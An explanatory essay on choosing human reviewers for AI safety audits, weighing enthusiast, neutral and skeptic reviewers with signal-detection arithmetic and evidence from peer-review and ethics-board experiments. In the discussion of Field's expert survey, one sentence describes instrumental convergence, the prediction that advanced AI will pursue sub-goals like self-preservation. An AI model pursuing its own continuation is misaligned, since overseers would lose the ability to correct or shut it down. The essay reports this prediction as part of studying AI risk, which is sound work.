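# Should AI safety reviewers be chosen for enthusiasm, neutrality or skepticism?

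## How a reviewer's attitude can change a safety decision

Before a product goes into use, safety reviewers judge whether its dangers are small enough to accept. Medicines and nuclear reactors have gone through such reviews for decades, and advanced AI systems are beginning to face similar scrutiny. By early December 2026, a White House body called the SI Force had given the developers of the most capable systems until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Three bills before Congress would go further and let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organizations. All of these approaches require someone to choose the reviewers.

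Most people who know enough to review AI safety already have views about AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Some 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought that the risks outweighed the benefits. The paper also describes an earlier survey in which Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and how much benefit they saw. Only 0.2% came out as indifferent. The largest group, 41%, saw high risks and high benefits, which is a kind of middle position but still an opinion. Both surveys had response rates of about 8%, and both asked about AI in general, so they can't show what these people would expect of a particular model. But they do suggest that an official who wants reviewers with no view at all will find very few.

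Whether the official should care what candidates think of the technology depends on how a reviewer's attitude affects a decision. It helps to define some terms first.

### Attitude, interest and expertise

A reviewer's *prior attitude* is what they thought of a technology before seeing the evidence in the case at hand. An *enthusiast* expects the technology to be safe and worthwhile, a *skeptic* expects it to be dangerous or oversold, and a *neutral* has no settled expectation. A researcher who thinks language models are mostly hype may therefore expect them to do little harm, so the skeptics who matter for an AI safety threshold are those who expect danger. *Attitude screening* means selecting, excluding or balancing reviewers by prior attitude.

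A *conflict of interest* is a financial, career or institutional stake in the outcome, such as owning shares in the developer. A reviewer who once wrote a book calling such AI systems unsafe has an attitude rather than a conflict of interest. Lawyers also use a narrower term, *prejudgment*, for deciding a particular case before hearing it, which is the legal ground for removing a decision maker. A reviewer can believe that most frontier models are unsafe without having prejudged the one under review.

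The line between a stake and an opinion is contested. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, offered some rules of thumb from biomedical research for distinguishing conflicts of interest from other interests. A person can in principle get rid of a conflict, for instance by selling shares, but cannot shed their disciplinary training. A conflict also pushes judgment in a consistent direction, and its influence can spread well beyond one person, as when an industry sponsors a whole literature. A reviewer's prior attitude is hard to classify by these rules. Reviewers can't get rid of an opinion the way they can sell shares, which suggests that it is only an interest. But in a yes-or-no safety decision, a skeptic's leaning is about as predictable as a shareholder's, which makes it look like a conflict.

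Most writers on medical research would call a reviewer's strong attitude a conflict of interest. In *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research*, Bauer, Orchard and colleagues (2025) reviewed 206 publications and found that 96% counted non-financial interests as conflicts. The category was broad enough to include loyalty to a school of thought and a strong attitude toward the answer to a scientific question. The 96% figure reflects opinion more than evidence, since 45% of the publications were editorials, letters and similar pieces. Writers on both sides of the question complained that there is no objective test for when an interest becomes a conflict.

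Confusing financial interests with personal beliefs can lead to odd results. Bero and Grundy describe *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco*, a 2005 Scottish case in which a judge ruled against a lifelong smoker. He considered the tobacco company's well-paid expert witnesses less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, because the unpaid experts had devoted their careers to the research. By his reasoning, payment is less worrying than belief, but Bero and Grundy cite substantial evidence that industry money skews research and no comparable evidence that belief does.

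The US National Academies, which convene expert committees to advise the government, treat conflicts of interest differently from strong opinions. Under their *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), a conflict of interest is an interest, ordinarily financial, that the committee's work could directly affect. It normally keeps a person off the committee. A fixed position that someone has taken in speeches or articles is ordinarily only a "potential source of bias", which the institution weighs when it puts the committee together. The exception is someone who holds an office tied to the position, such as the current president of a society that espouses it.

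In practice, though, attitude, stake and expertise tend to occur together. Bauer and colleagues found that writers repeatedly noted that people who have worked longest in a field hold the firmest views and have the most social and professional ties, while those with the fewest interests tend to know the least. Career choice probably strengthens the link, because people who think a technology is promising build it and people who fear it study its dangers, so both groups' salaries and reputations come to depend on the views they started with.

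In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with a set of statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. Answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas from safety research such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals like self-preservation. The most concerned were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program, so the exact averages deserve little weight, but the direction of the difference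 still matters when choosing a panel. Asking for people who know the safety literature will bring in skeptics, and asking for experienced engineers will bring in a larger share of people who think the risks are overstated, even if nobody mentions attitude.

### Four rules for choosing

An appointing body can choose reviewers with a particular attitude to offset a bias it believes the process would otherwise have. This only works if the body knows the direction of that bias.

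An organization can exclude reviewers with strong attitudes, but the people left may know little, as Bauer and colleagues describe. Bero and Grundy add that people who claim to be neutral also have a stake, and that excluding everyone else gives them a privileged position.

An organization can *balance* a panel by appointing people with opposing views of the technology. Bero and Grundy prefer this approach. In their imagined grant panel, prospective members write a statement about who they are and how that might affect their judgment, and the organizers reselect the panel if some positions are over- or under-represented. Financial conflicts go through a separate, stricter process, in which conflicted members must be a minority and leave the room for the relevant applications. The National Academies also balance their panels, but their 2003 policy excludes anyone who is "totally committed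 to a particular point of view" and unwilling to consider contrary evidence, or who gives others good reason to think so.

An organization can also ignore attitude and choose reviewers on competence alone. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) applies a mild version of this approach to the boards that oversee the institution's own programs. Those boards should have a range of perspectives, but once appointed, a member who has published an opinion on the matter under discussion can still take full part in the decision. The member must tell their colleagues about the opinion, and the colleagues can discount what the member says accordingly. A financial conflict bars a member from the matter altogether.

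Each rule for choosing reviewers depends on a guess about how their attitudes harm safety decisions. Selecting for a particular attitude makes sense if reviewers are biased in a known direction, balancing attitudes makes sense if opposing biases cancel out, and ignoring attitude makes sense if competence matters far more than anything else.

### Three ways an attitude can act

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics developed in the 1950s, makes the guesses precise. *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter by Landy, sets out the standard version, which applies equally to airport baggage screeners and to radiologists reading mammograms. Suppose that a reviewer combines everything they learn about an AI system into one score, with a higher score meaning more worrying evidence. Dangerous systems score higher on average than safe ones, but the evidence is noisy and the two groups'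 scores overlap. The reviewer picks a cutoff and rejects any system that scores above it.

A reviewer can make a *false approval*, which clears a dangerous system, or a *false rejection*, which blocks a safe one. The reviewer's *threshold* is how strong the evidence of danger must be before they reject a system. Raising it produces more false approvals and fewer false rejections, and lowering it does the reverse. *Discernment* is how well the reviewer tells dangerous systems from safe ones, whatever the threshold. The theory's measure of this is *d*, the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Only a higher *d* lets a reviewer reduce both errors at once.

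The best cutoff follows from a comparison of expected costs. A reviewer should say no when the probability of danger, given the score, times the cost of a false approval exceeds the probability of safety times the cost of a false rejection. Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score would be from a dangerous system than from a safe one. The ratio has to exceed

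b = (P(safe) × cost of false rejection) / (P(dangerous) × cost of false approval),

where the two probabilities are the ones the reviewer held before seeing the score. If the scores in each group follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, and safe systems average 0, then the likelihood ratio at a score x is exp(dx − d²/2). Setting that equal to b and taking logarithms gives

best cutoff = d/2 + ln(b)/d.

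A reviewer's attitude can affect this formula through the starting probability of danger. Someone who thinks dangerous systems are rare has a large b and demands strong evidence before rejecting one. Attitude can also affect how bad the reviewer thinks each kind of error is. A skeptic may think a false approval catastrophic, while an enthusiast thinks a delayed product is nearly as bad. Because b is a product of these two factors, an observer who sees only a reviewer's decisions can't separate their effects, but they call for different remedies. Data on past systems can correct a mistaken probability. How bad a false approval is compared with a false rejection is partly a question of values, and there is a fair case that whoever appoints the reviewers should decide it.

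A reviewer's attitude can also bias how they read the evidence. An enthusiast may dismiss a worrying test result as an artifact but accept a reassuring one from a test no better designed. Experiments on journal reviewers have shown that prior beliefs can influence judgment in this way. If a reviewer lowered every system's score by the same amount, the effect would be the same as shifting the cutoff. But the discount usually depends on how easy a result is to explain away, so some dangerous systems end up ranked as less risky than safe ones. The reviewer becomes worse at telling dangerous systems from safe ones, and adjusting the cutoff can't fix this.

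### A worked example

Take a stream of AI systems of which 10% are dangerous. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0 for safe systems and 1.5 for dangerous ones, so *d* is 1.5. A false approval costs 9 and a false rejection costs 1. The numbers are hypothetical, and they are convenient because approving everything and rejecting everything then cost the same, 0.90 per system on average. Three reviewers agree about the costs and read the evidence equally well. They differ only in the share of systems they believe to be dangerous: 2% for the enthusiast, 10% for the neutral and 40% for the skeptic. (A neutral in the strict sense has no settled expectation; here the neutral goes by the true rate.)

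| | Enthusiast | Neutral | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed share dangerous | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| b | 5.44 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Cutoff | 1.88 | 0.75 | −0.44 |
| Safe systems rejected | 3.0% | 22.7% | 67.2% |
| Dangerous systems approved | 64.8% | 22.7% | 2.6% |
| Expected loss per system | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Loss if a false approval really costs 100 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 0.86 |
| Loss if 2% are really dangerous | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
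| Loss if 40% are really dangerous | 2.35 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The enthusiast approves nearly two thirds of the dangerous systems, and the skeptic blocks two thirds of the safe ones. Their losses are almost equal, at about one and a half times the neutral reviewer's. Either is still better than no review. Nobody could tell from the votes alone what the skeptic believes, because a reviewer who put the share of dangerous systems at 10% and the loss from a false approval at 54 would have exactly the same cutoff.

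The neutral reviewer does best here because they correctly estimate how common dangerous systems are, not because they are moderate. The last two rows of the table keep the same cutoffs but change the share of systems that are dangerous. If only 2% are dangerous, the enthusiast does best, and if 40% are, the skeptic does. This is a problem for AI, because experts dispute the true rate. Calling a reviewer neutral because their view is midway between two camps assumes that the true rate is also midway.

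Misjudging the harm from an error matters even more. Suppose the loss from a false approval is really 100, but all three reviewers keep the cutoffs they chose when they believed it was 9. The expected losses are now about 6.5 for the enthusiast, 2.5 for the neutral and 0.86 for the skeptic. A government that suspects its reviewers of underrating a catastrophe could therefore reasonably appoint skeptics. It could do slightly better by telling a neutral the true loss, which would lower the neutral's cutoff to −0.86 and the expected loss to 0.82. Rejecting every system would give an expected loss of 0.90, so a review improves little on a ban when one error is a hundred times worse than the other and the evidence is this noisy.

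Telling neutral reviewers how bad each kind of error would be works only if they then adjust their cutoff for raising an alarm by the right amount. Landy reports that people do this poorly when what they are looking for is very rare or very common. The problem is acute for baggage screeners because bombs are rare, which favors a high cutoff, but missing one is a disaster, which favors a low one. Reviewers of AI systems may well be in the same position. If an appointing body doubts that its instructions will have the intended effect, it has some reason to prefer reviewers who already lean the way it wants.

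Discernment affects the loss more than any of this. With the original costs, raising the neutral's *d* from 1.5 to 2.5 reduces the loss from 0.41 to about 0.19. An enthusiast with a *d* of 2.5 loses 0.28 and a skeptic 0.29, so either of them, despite their mistaken beliefs, does better than a neutral with accurate beliefs and a *d* of 1.5. Bias in how a reviewer reads the evidence lowers *d*. If misreading adds as much noise as the evidence already had, *d* falls from 1.5 to about 1.06, and a reviewer with the neutral's cutoff loses 0.54.

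Accepting some bias in reviewers can improve their judgment of quality, at least in science funding. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that grant evaluators at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which drew on more than 100,000 applications. Each additional permanent committee member who worked on related topics raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3% and made the committee over 50% more sensitive to the application's quality. Li measured quality by the publications and citations from the preliminary work behind each application, because scientists usually publish that work whether or not they get the money, so the measure doesn't favor funded applicants.

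In Li's study of grant review, reviewers' expertise improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them, and Li warned that seeking impartial evaluators could make decisions worse. But a poor grant wastes some money, whereas in a safety review a false approval can do far more harm than a false rejection. Li said in 2013 that in financial regulation bias might well do more harm than expertise does good, and that nobody yet knew.

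### From one reviewer to a panel

Appointing several reviewers and taking a majority vote averages out some of the noise. With the original costs and a *d* of 1.5, a panel of three neutrals who each see independent evidence about the same system loses 0.24, compared with 0.41 for one neutral alone. A balanced panel of one enthusiast, one neutral and one skeptic loses about 0.30. This is much less than any of its members would lose alone, but more than three neutrals lose, because the neutrals all have accurate beliefs. On the balanced panel, the enthusiast and the skeptic often cancel each other's votes, which leaves the decision to the neutral.

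A panel of three enthusiasts has a loss of 0.65, which is worse than the 0.61 for a single enthusiast. For skeptics, the loss rises from 0.63 to 0.67. Voting reduces errors that differ from person to person, but here it amplifies the bias that all the members share. Each enthusiast approves a dangerous system 65% of the time, while a majority of three does so 72% of the time. This is the strongest reason in the arithmetic for considering attitude at all. An official who ignores attitude and recruits from a single professional community may assemble such a panel by accident.

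Changing the voting rule can partly substitute for changing the panel. The loss falls to 0.32 for three enthusiasts if any one of them can block a system, and to 0.34 for three skeptics if all of them must agree to block one. Both results are close to the balanced panel's, but whoever writes the rule has to know which way the members lean.

### What the model leaves out

Real reviewers read the same test reports and depend on the same access to the system, often on the developer's terms, so their evidence isn't independent and a flaw in the tests misleads all of them. In the extreme case, all three see an identical score. The majority then always follows the reviewer with the middle cutoff, and a balanced panel, three neutrals and a single neutral all have the same loss, 0.41. Most real panels must fall between this case and full independence. The more evidence reviewers share, the less three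 neutrals gain over a balanced panel, and the less either panel gains over one well-chosen reviewer.

In the model, members also vote without discussion. If they talked first, a skeptic might point out a failure the others had missed, which would improve everyone's discernment and be a reason for balance. But members might just as easily defer to whoever is most senior or most certain. The National Academies' 2025 policy describes a version of this concern, that a board will give a colleague too much weight because they work for the sponsoring agency or company.

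The example also leaves out effort. It gives every reviewer the same *d*, but discernment depends partly on how hard a person looks, and a reviewer with a side to defend may look harder than one without. With the original costs, though, an enthusiast or a skeptic would need about 40% more discernment to match the neutral reviewer, a *d* of about 2.1 instead of 1.5.

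## Journal and grant reviewers: experiments on prior belief

Peer review, in which scientific journals and funding agencies ask outside researchers to judge papers and grant applications, suits experiments on reviewers' beliefs. An editor can change one feature of a paper and send each version to a random half of the reviewers, while a regulator with one real reactor to license can't do anything similar. Any gap between the two halves' scores then comes from the changed feature or from chance.

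### Same methods, different results

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) reports what was apparently the first controlled experiment of this kind. Psychologists at the time disagreed about whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviorists, who used rewards widely in therapy and classrooms, mostly denied this. Mahoney invented a study in which preschool children won toy prizes for solving puzzles, and researchers measured how much the children still played with puzzles weeks later.

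Mahoney took 75 guest reviewers from the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, a strongly behaviorist journal, and randomly divided them into five groups. Everyone read the same introduction and methods. One group saw results that favored behaviorism. Another saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so the results went against behaviorism. A third saw no results at all. The other two groups saw ambiguous results, followed by a discussion that interpreted them either for or against behaviorism. Sixty-seven reviewers replied, and their average scores on a scale from 0 to 6 were as follows.

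| | Favorable results | Unfavorable results | No results | Ambiguous, favorable discussion | Ambiguous, unfavorable discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Noticed an error in the paper | 25% | 71% | 36% | 54% | 29% |

Reviewers who saw favorable results rated the identical methods 1.8 points higher than reviewers who saw unfavorable results. Those who saw favorable results usually recommended accepting the paper with moderate revisions, while the others leaned toward rejection or major revision.

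The last row of the table comes from a typing mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. The paper described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. About 3 of the 12 reviewers who were given favorable results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who were given unfavorable results. This difference matters more for safety review than the ratings do, because any reviewer could have found the mistake. A reviewer who checks less carefully when a test gives the expected answer will miss flaws in the tests that make a dangerous product look safe.

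The two groups with ambiguous results fit this explanation less well. Reviewers who read the unfavorable discussion caught the mistake less often than those who read the favorable one, the opposite of what we would expect if unwelcome conclusions made reviewers look harder. Ambiguous results also received worse recommendations than results that plainly contradicted behaviorism, so these reviewers seem to have disliked unclear data at least as much as unwelcome data.

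Mahoney inferred the reviewers' attitudes from the journal they worked for rather than asking them. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, adds that the groups were so small that a chance difference in expertise or leniency could have produced the gaps between them. Reviewers who read the same version barely agreed. Their agreement on the methods was 0.03, where 1 would be perfect, although they had predicted 0.69. Boudreau concludes that Mahoney showed this bias can occur but did not establish how large it is.

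Mahoney's reviewers also all came from one camp, so he couldn't check whether behaviorism's opponents would show the opposite preference. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, dealt with both this problem and that of having to infer reviewers' attitudes. He had 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences read background material on invented scientific questions, written to give them either weak or strong beliefs. The students then judged the quality of research reports that agreed or disagreed with those beliefs. They gave higher ratings to the reports that agreed, and the difference was larger among students with strong beliefs. Since Koehler had supplied the beliefs, he could be fairly sure that they caused the difference, and that it didn't depend on having a career or reputation at stake.

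Koehler then surveyed practicing scientists on both sides of a real controversy: parapsychologists, who study alleged psychic powers, and skeptics of their field. Again, the scientists gave higher marks for quality to reports that agreed with their position. In both studies the difference was larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomized properly. An official who wants to limit the influence of reviewers' attitudes could therefore ask them narrow questions about a safety test before asking whether it is convincing.

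### An unconventional remedy

Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow (2000) varied the treatment instead of the results. They wrote two versions of a short report on an invented trial of an appetite suppressant. The suppressant was hydroxycitrate, a conventional drug, in one version and homeopathic sulphur in the other, and the versions were otherwise identical. They randomly assigned each of 398 reviewers one version. Garrow, who edited a nutrition journal, sent the reports out on its letterhead so that the reviewers would believe the reports were real.

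The response rate was 41.7%, and 141 of the forms were usable. The odds that a reviewer would rate the paper as important were three times as high for the conventional drug as for the homeopathic remedy. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 8.25, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large. On a separate continuous scale, the median rating was 67% for the drug and 57% for the remedy. If the reviewers most hostile to homeopathy didn't reply, the experiment understated reviewers' hostility.

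The journalist Geoff Watts reported that the reviewers also scored eight elements of the paper, including its methodology and reliability. He wrote that none of these scores differed significantly between the versions. Reviewers seem to have marked down the homeopathic paper's importance without finding anything specific wrong with it. Garrow was surprised that the gap was so small, and thought a sound trial of an unconventional remedy would still have a good chance of publication.

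Robin Fox, who edited the journal that published the study, objected to deceiving reviewers because editors depend on their trust. Green argued in *Biased Reviewers?* that labeling one treatment "unconventional" had conditioned the reviewers to look for faults. He seems to have misunderstood the design, since the reviewers didn't know they were in an experiment and the two versions differed only in the remedy. But Green also asked whether there was any scientific reason to expect the unconventional treatment to work. There is very little reason to expect homeopathic sulphur to work, and reviewers who know this may be right to think less of a trial that reports success.

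### Bias or correct reasoning

Koehler examined this defense with a Bayesian analysis of his own results and found that the agreement effect might be justifiable, although he also gave arguments against building such reasoning into scientific judgment.

A simple example shows how the defense works. Suppose that a reviewer is 90% sure that a hypothesis is true and thinks that 70% of studies in the field are sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. A sound study will then agree with the reviewer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and an unsound one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule,

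P(sound, if it agrees) = (0.7 × 0.82) / (0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.79

P(sound, if it disagrees) = (0.7 × 0.18) / (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.46.

So the reviewer should trust the agreeable study much more, even if the two papers describe identical methods. The gap grows with the strength of the belief, as it did among Koehler's students. A reviewer who is 99% sure should put the probability at 0.81 for the agreeable study and 0.34 for the other, while one with no leaning should put both at 0.70. This reasoning also predicts Mahoney's pattern, in which reviewers who saw no results rated the methods between the other two groups' ratings.

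MacCoun (1998) calls the defensible version "skeptical processing". In the terms used earlier, two people who do it have different thresholds but may have equal discernment. If a reviewer gives an unwelcome study lower marks, we can't tell from the marks alone whether the reviewer is processing it skeptically or misreading the evidence.

One way to tell them apart is to check whether the reviewer's belief changes by the right amount. In the example, the disagreeing study should reduce the reviewer's confidence in the hypothesis from 90% to 72%. A reviewer who first marks the study down to 0.46 for being surprising, and then treats 0.46 as an independent assessment of its quality, counts the same belief twice and reduces their confidence only to 81%. To detect this, an experimenter would have to ask reviewers for their beliefs before and after reading the study, as well as for a score.

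It also helps to ask reviewers about things they can check on the page, because a surprising result is no reason to think that the authors described their randomization badly. Koehler's effect shrank on specific questions, and Resch, Ernst and Garrow found no significant difference on theirs. These results fit the Bayesian defense fairly well, but they would also fit a prejudice that affects answers more when a question is vague. Mahoney's misprint doesn't settle the matter either, because a reviewer with limited time may sensibly search harder for mistakes when a result looks wrong. Even when this is reasonable for each reviewer, it can be bad for the journal, since mistakes survive in papers whose results reviewers agree with.

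The most direct test would be to check whether the studies that reviewers marked down failed to replicate more often than others. Without that test, the Bayesian defense shows only that a reviewer is consistent. Koehler's parapsychologists and skeptics could both have reasoned perfectly from their starting beliefs, even though the two sides' beliefs about psychic powers can't both be right.

Parapsychology also shows what can go wrong when the standard of evidence depends on the belief being tested. Williams, in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?*, complains that skeptics almost universally demand a different standard for psychic research, which leaves it unclear what evidence would be enough. He discusses proposals to use a Bayesian framework so that people state their assumptions openly. A safety panel could similarly have members write down how likely they think a failure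 is before they see the test results.

A panel can also mislead the official who appointed it, even if every member reasons correctly. Suppose three enthusiasts all mark down a test because its worrying result surprises them. The official may take their ratings as three separate findings that the test is weak, when all three reflect the same prior belief. Asking members to judge a test's design before they learn its result would prevent this, and Mahoney suggested the same remedy for journals. However, his reviewers complained about having to judge half a paper, and they agreed so little about the methods that their ratings would still be noisy if the results were hidden.

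### The cost of excluding people close to the work

An agency could avoid agreement effects by excluding everyone with a view on a topic, but it would lose expertise. Li estimated this loss in the study of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) described earlier. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Because reviewers tend to cite good scientists, simply comparing applicants with and without close reviewers would have been misleading. Li (2013) explains in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, a draft of the study, that each committee has permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who are equally qualified but have less influence. To control for applicant quality, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members but by different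 numbers of permanent members.

Having one more close permanent member on the review panel helped an applicant as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Even so, Li estimated that treating applicants with close reviewers like everyone else would reduce the quality of the research NIH funds by 2 to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives the published paper's estimate as about 3%. Li also told the association that a field that looks like a closed club may put off students from outside it, a harm of favoritism that the estimate leaves out.

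Li's theoretical model also suggests a limit to how biased a reviewer can be and still be useful. In the model, a reviewer recommends an application from their own area if its expected quality exceeds the usual standard minus a bonus for the reviewer's bias. As long as the bonus is small, the committee does well to follow the recommendation. Above a certain size, the committee can no longer learn anything from the recommendation and ignores it, wasting the reviewer's expertise. As a rough test, an appointing body could ask whether colleagues can imagine any evidence that would make a reviewer with known views vote the other way.

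Reviewers can be harsher on work close to their own. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a competition for small research grants at a leading university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, for 2,130 pairs in all. They measured the distance between evaluator and proposal by comparing the medical subject headings of the proposal with those of the evaluator's publications. The closest evaluators scored a proposal 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones (standard error 0.33). This is a substantial effect, about half the standard deviation of the scores that different evaluators gave the same proposal (1.7). In simulations, using only the closest experts moved proposals by more than 30 places in the ranking. Boudreau and colleagues think close experts gave lower scores because they noticed more flaws.

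Li found that closeness helped applicants, while Boudreau and colleagues found that it hurt them. Differences between the settings may explain this. NIH reviewers know who the applicant is, and some gain when their own field gets money. The evaluators in the university competition didn't know whose proposal they were reading. Closeness probably makes reviewers both better at spotting faults and somewhat loyal, and hiding the names removes much of the loyalty. Reviewers of an advanced AI system will usually know who built it, so the NIH is the better comparison.

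Some of this loyalty may be to ideas more than to people. In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) studied reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, whose reviewers are supposed to judge only whether the work is valid. Scores were about 0.11 points higher on a four-point scale for each step closer a reviewer was to the authors in the co-authorship network. Distant reviewers also gave higher scores than very distant ones, though neither group had much to gain from a favor. Teplitskiy and colleagues concluded that much of the gap reflects different schools of thought, and that recusing an author's close associates would not remove it. Their data are observational, so closely connected researchers may also be better at recognizing each other's good work.

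Journals sometimes let authors suggest their own reviewers, which provides a natural test of what happens when an interested party chooses. *Differences in Review Quality and Recommendations for Publication Between Peer Reviewers Suggested by Authors or by Editors* (Schroter, Tite and colleagues, 2006) compared 788 reviews of 329 manuscripts at ten biomedical journals. The reviews were about equally good, but the odds of recommending acceptance were 1.64 times as high among reviewers whom authors had suggested. A developer that picks its own safety auditors might likewise get careful, well-written reports with more lenient verdicts, and grading the reports for quality would not reveal the leniency. Journal editors seem to have dealt with this leniency, since the final decision went each way about half the time when the two kinds of reviewer disagreed.

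### What has held up

Boudreau's 2026 review covers 52 published experiments from working journals, conferences and funding agencies. He finds that changes in procedure often affect how reviewers behave but seldom affect their verdicts. In one trial, a medical journal paid reviewers $250, and the share of invitations that led to a completed review rose by 7.6 percentage points, with no visible change in the quality of the reviews. Written feedback and mentoring did not measurably improve reviews either. Verdicts do change with the choice of reviewer. This gives an appointing body some reason to consider selection before relying on training, although none of these training programs tried to correct a reviewer's prior attitude.

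There is little evidence on how to choose reviewers. About 18 of the experiments concern hiding authors' names, while Boudreau discusses only four trials that deliberately changed who reviewed, and none of those four selected reviewers for what they already believed. Three of them added a specialist. In the largest of these three, medical journals took 400 manuscripts reviewing existing research and invited a librarian to help judge a random half. The rejection rate at the first decision was 13.8 percentage points higher for that half. The fourth trial is the university grant competition, which Boudreau helped run and considers the strongest of the four.

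Boudreau also notes that few studies have tested how panels combine their members' judgments. One exception is *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, a set of experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects and then saw other evaluators' scores. They were more likely to lower their own scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. A panel balanced between enthusiasts and skeptics might therefore move toward the skeptics' view once its members share their scores. This could be welcome in a safety review, but officials who expect opposing views to cancel out should know about it.

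Reviewers are better at rejecting bad work than at ranking good work. Boudreau describes a 1998 experiment in which the editors of an emergency medicine journal wrote a fake migraine trial with ten major errors. The 203 reviewers who replied missed about two thirds of these errors on average, yet only 15 recommended acceptance. Lab Manager reported that Arturo Casadevall and colleagues found that NIH review scores could separate very good research from very bad, but were poor at predicting which projects in the top fifth would be cited most. If safety review works the same way, a reviewer's attitude will matter least for systems with glaring faults and most for borderline ones.

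### Scores without a right answer

Nearly all of these experiments measured scores and recommendations. They can show that a belief or relationship changed a reviewer's verdict, but usually not which verdict was right, because nobody knew how good the paper or proposal was. Boudreau and colleagues, for example, couldn't tell whether the harsh scores from close experts were more accurate than the generous ones from distant experts.

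Li's citation measure came closest to an answer, but fashionable topics and well-known laboratories also attract citations. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* gives the example of a funder that ranks applicants by their institution's prestige without reading the proposals. If researchers at elite institutions get more citations anyway, this funder will appear to have good judgment.

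In experiments with planted errors, we know which errors reviewers should find, but the editors who ran the migraine study didn't record what their reviewers believed about the treatment. It would be better to ask reviewers for their views in advance, then randomly assign them favorable or unfavorable reports with the same known flaws. Mahoney's experiment came close to this because of an accidental misprint, but its comparison between favorable and unfavorable results is based on only 26 people.

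## Research ethics boards: values and inconsistent approvals

An institutional review board (IRB) decides whether a study on people may go ahead, so its work is closer to safety review than a journal referee's is. In the United States, researchers generally need an IRB's approval before they test a drug on patients or run a federally funded psychology experiment. The board weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits and checks how the researchers will obtain consent. It can approve the study, ask for changes or reject it. Most boards are at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

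Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), every board must have at least one member whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one with no personal or family connection to the institution. The matching rule for drug trials, reproduced in FindLaw's *IRB membership*, bars members with a conflicting interest from taking part in a review except to provide information. Neither rule screens members by their attitude to research, so someone who thinks most experiments exploit people is as eligible as someone who thinks most ethics review is a waste of time.

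### The same study with different politics

Stephen Ceci, Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin (1985) tested whether boards' values affect their verdicts. They sent about 150 university boards invented proposals for a study of hiring discrimination. In some, the study would test for discrimination against women and minorities, in some for "reverse discrimination" against white men, and in others for discrimination on less politically sensitive grounds, such as an applicant's weight. Some of the proposals raised ethical problems, because they involved deceiving participants or failing to tell them the truth afterwards.

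Boards rejected the politically sensitive proposals about twice as often as the others. They were also more likely to reject a study of discrimination against white men than an otherwise identical study of discrimination against women and minorities. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), who include Ceci, recount in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* that the boards' reasons sounded legitimate. For example, some boards objected that the sample was too small, but boards didn't apply this objection consistently to proposals with the same sample.

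A researcher who received such a rejection could not have told that politics played a part, because a small sample is a real weakness. The pattern appears only when someone compares verdicts on matched proposals. Clark and colleagues think that reviewers themselves are often unaware of such influences on their judgment. Those who are aware have a reason to keep quiet. Under federal rules, boards should not count a study's possible long-range effects on public policy as one of its risks, so a member who fears those effects can act on that fear only by objecting to something else. Requiring AI safety reviewers to explain their decisions would therefore not be enough to reveal the influence of their attitudes. An official would also have to check whether they raise the same objection to comparable systems.

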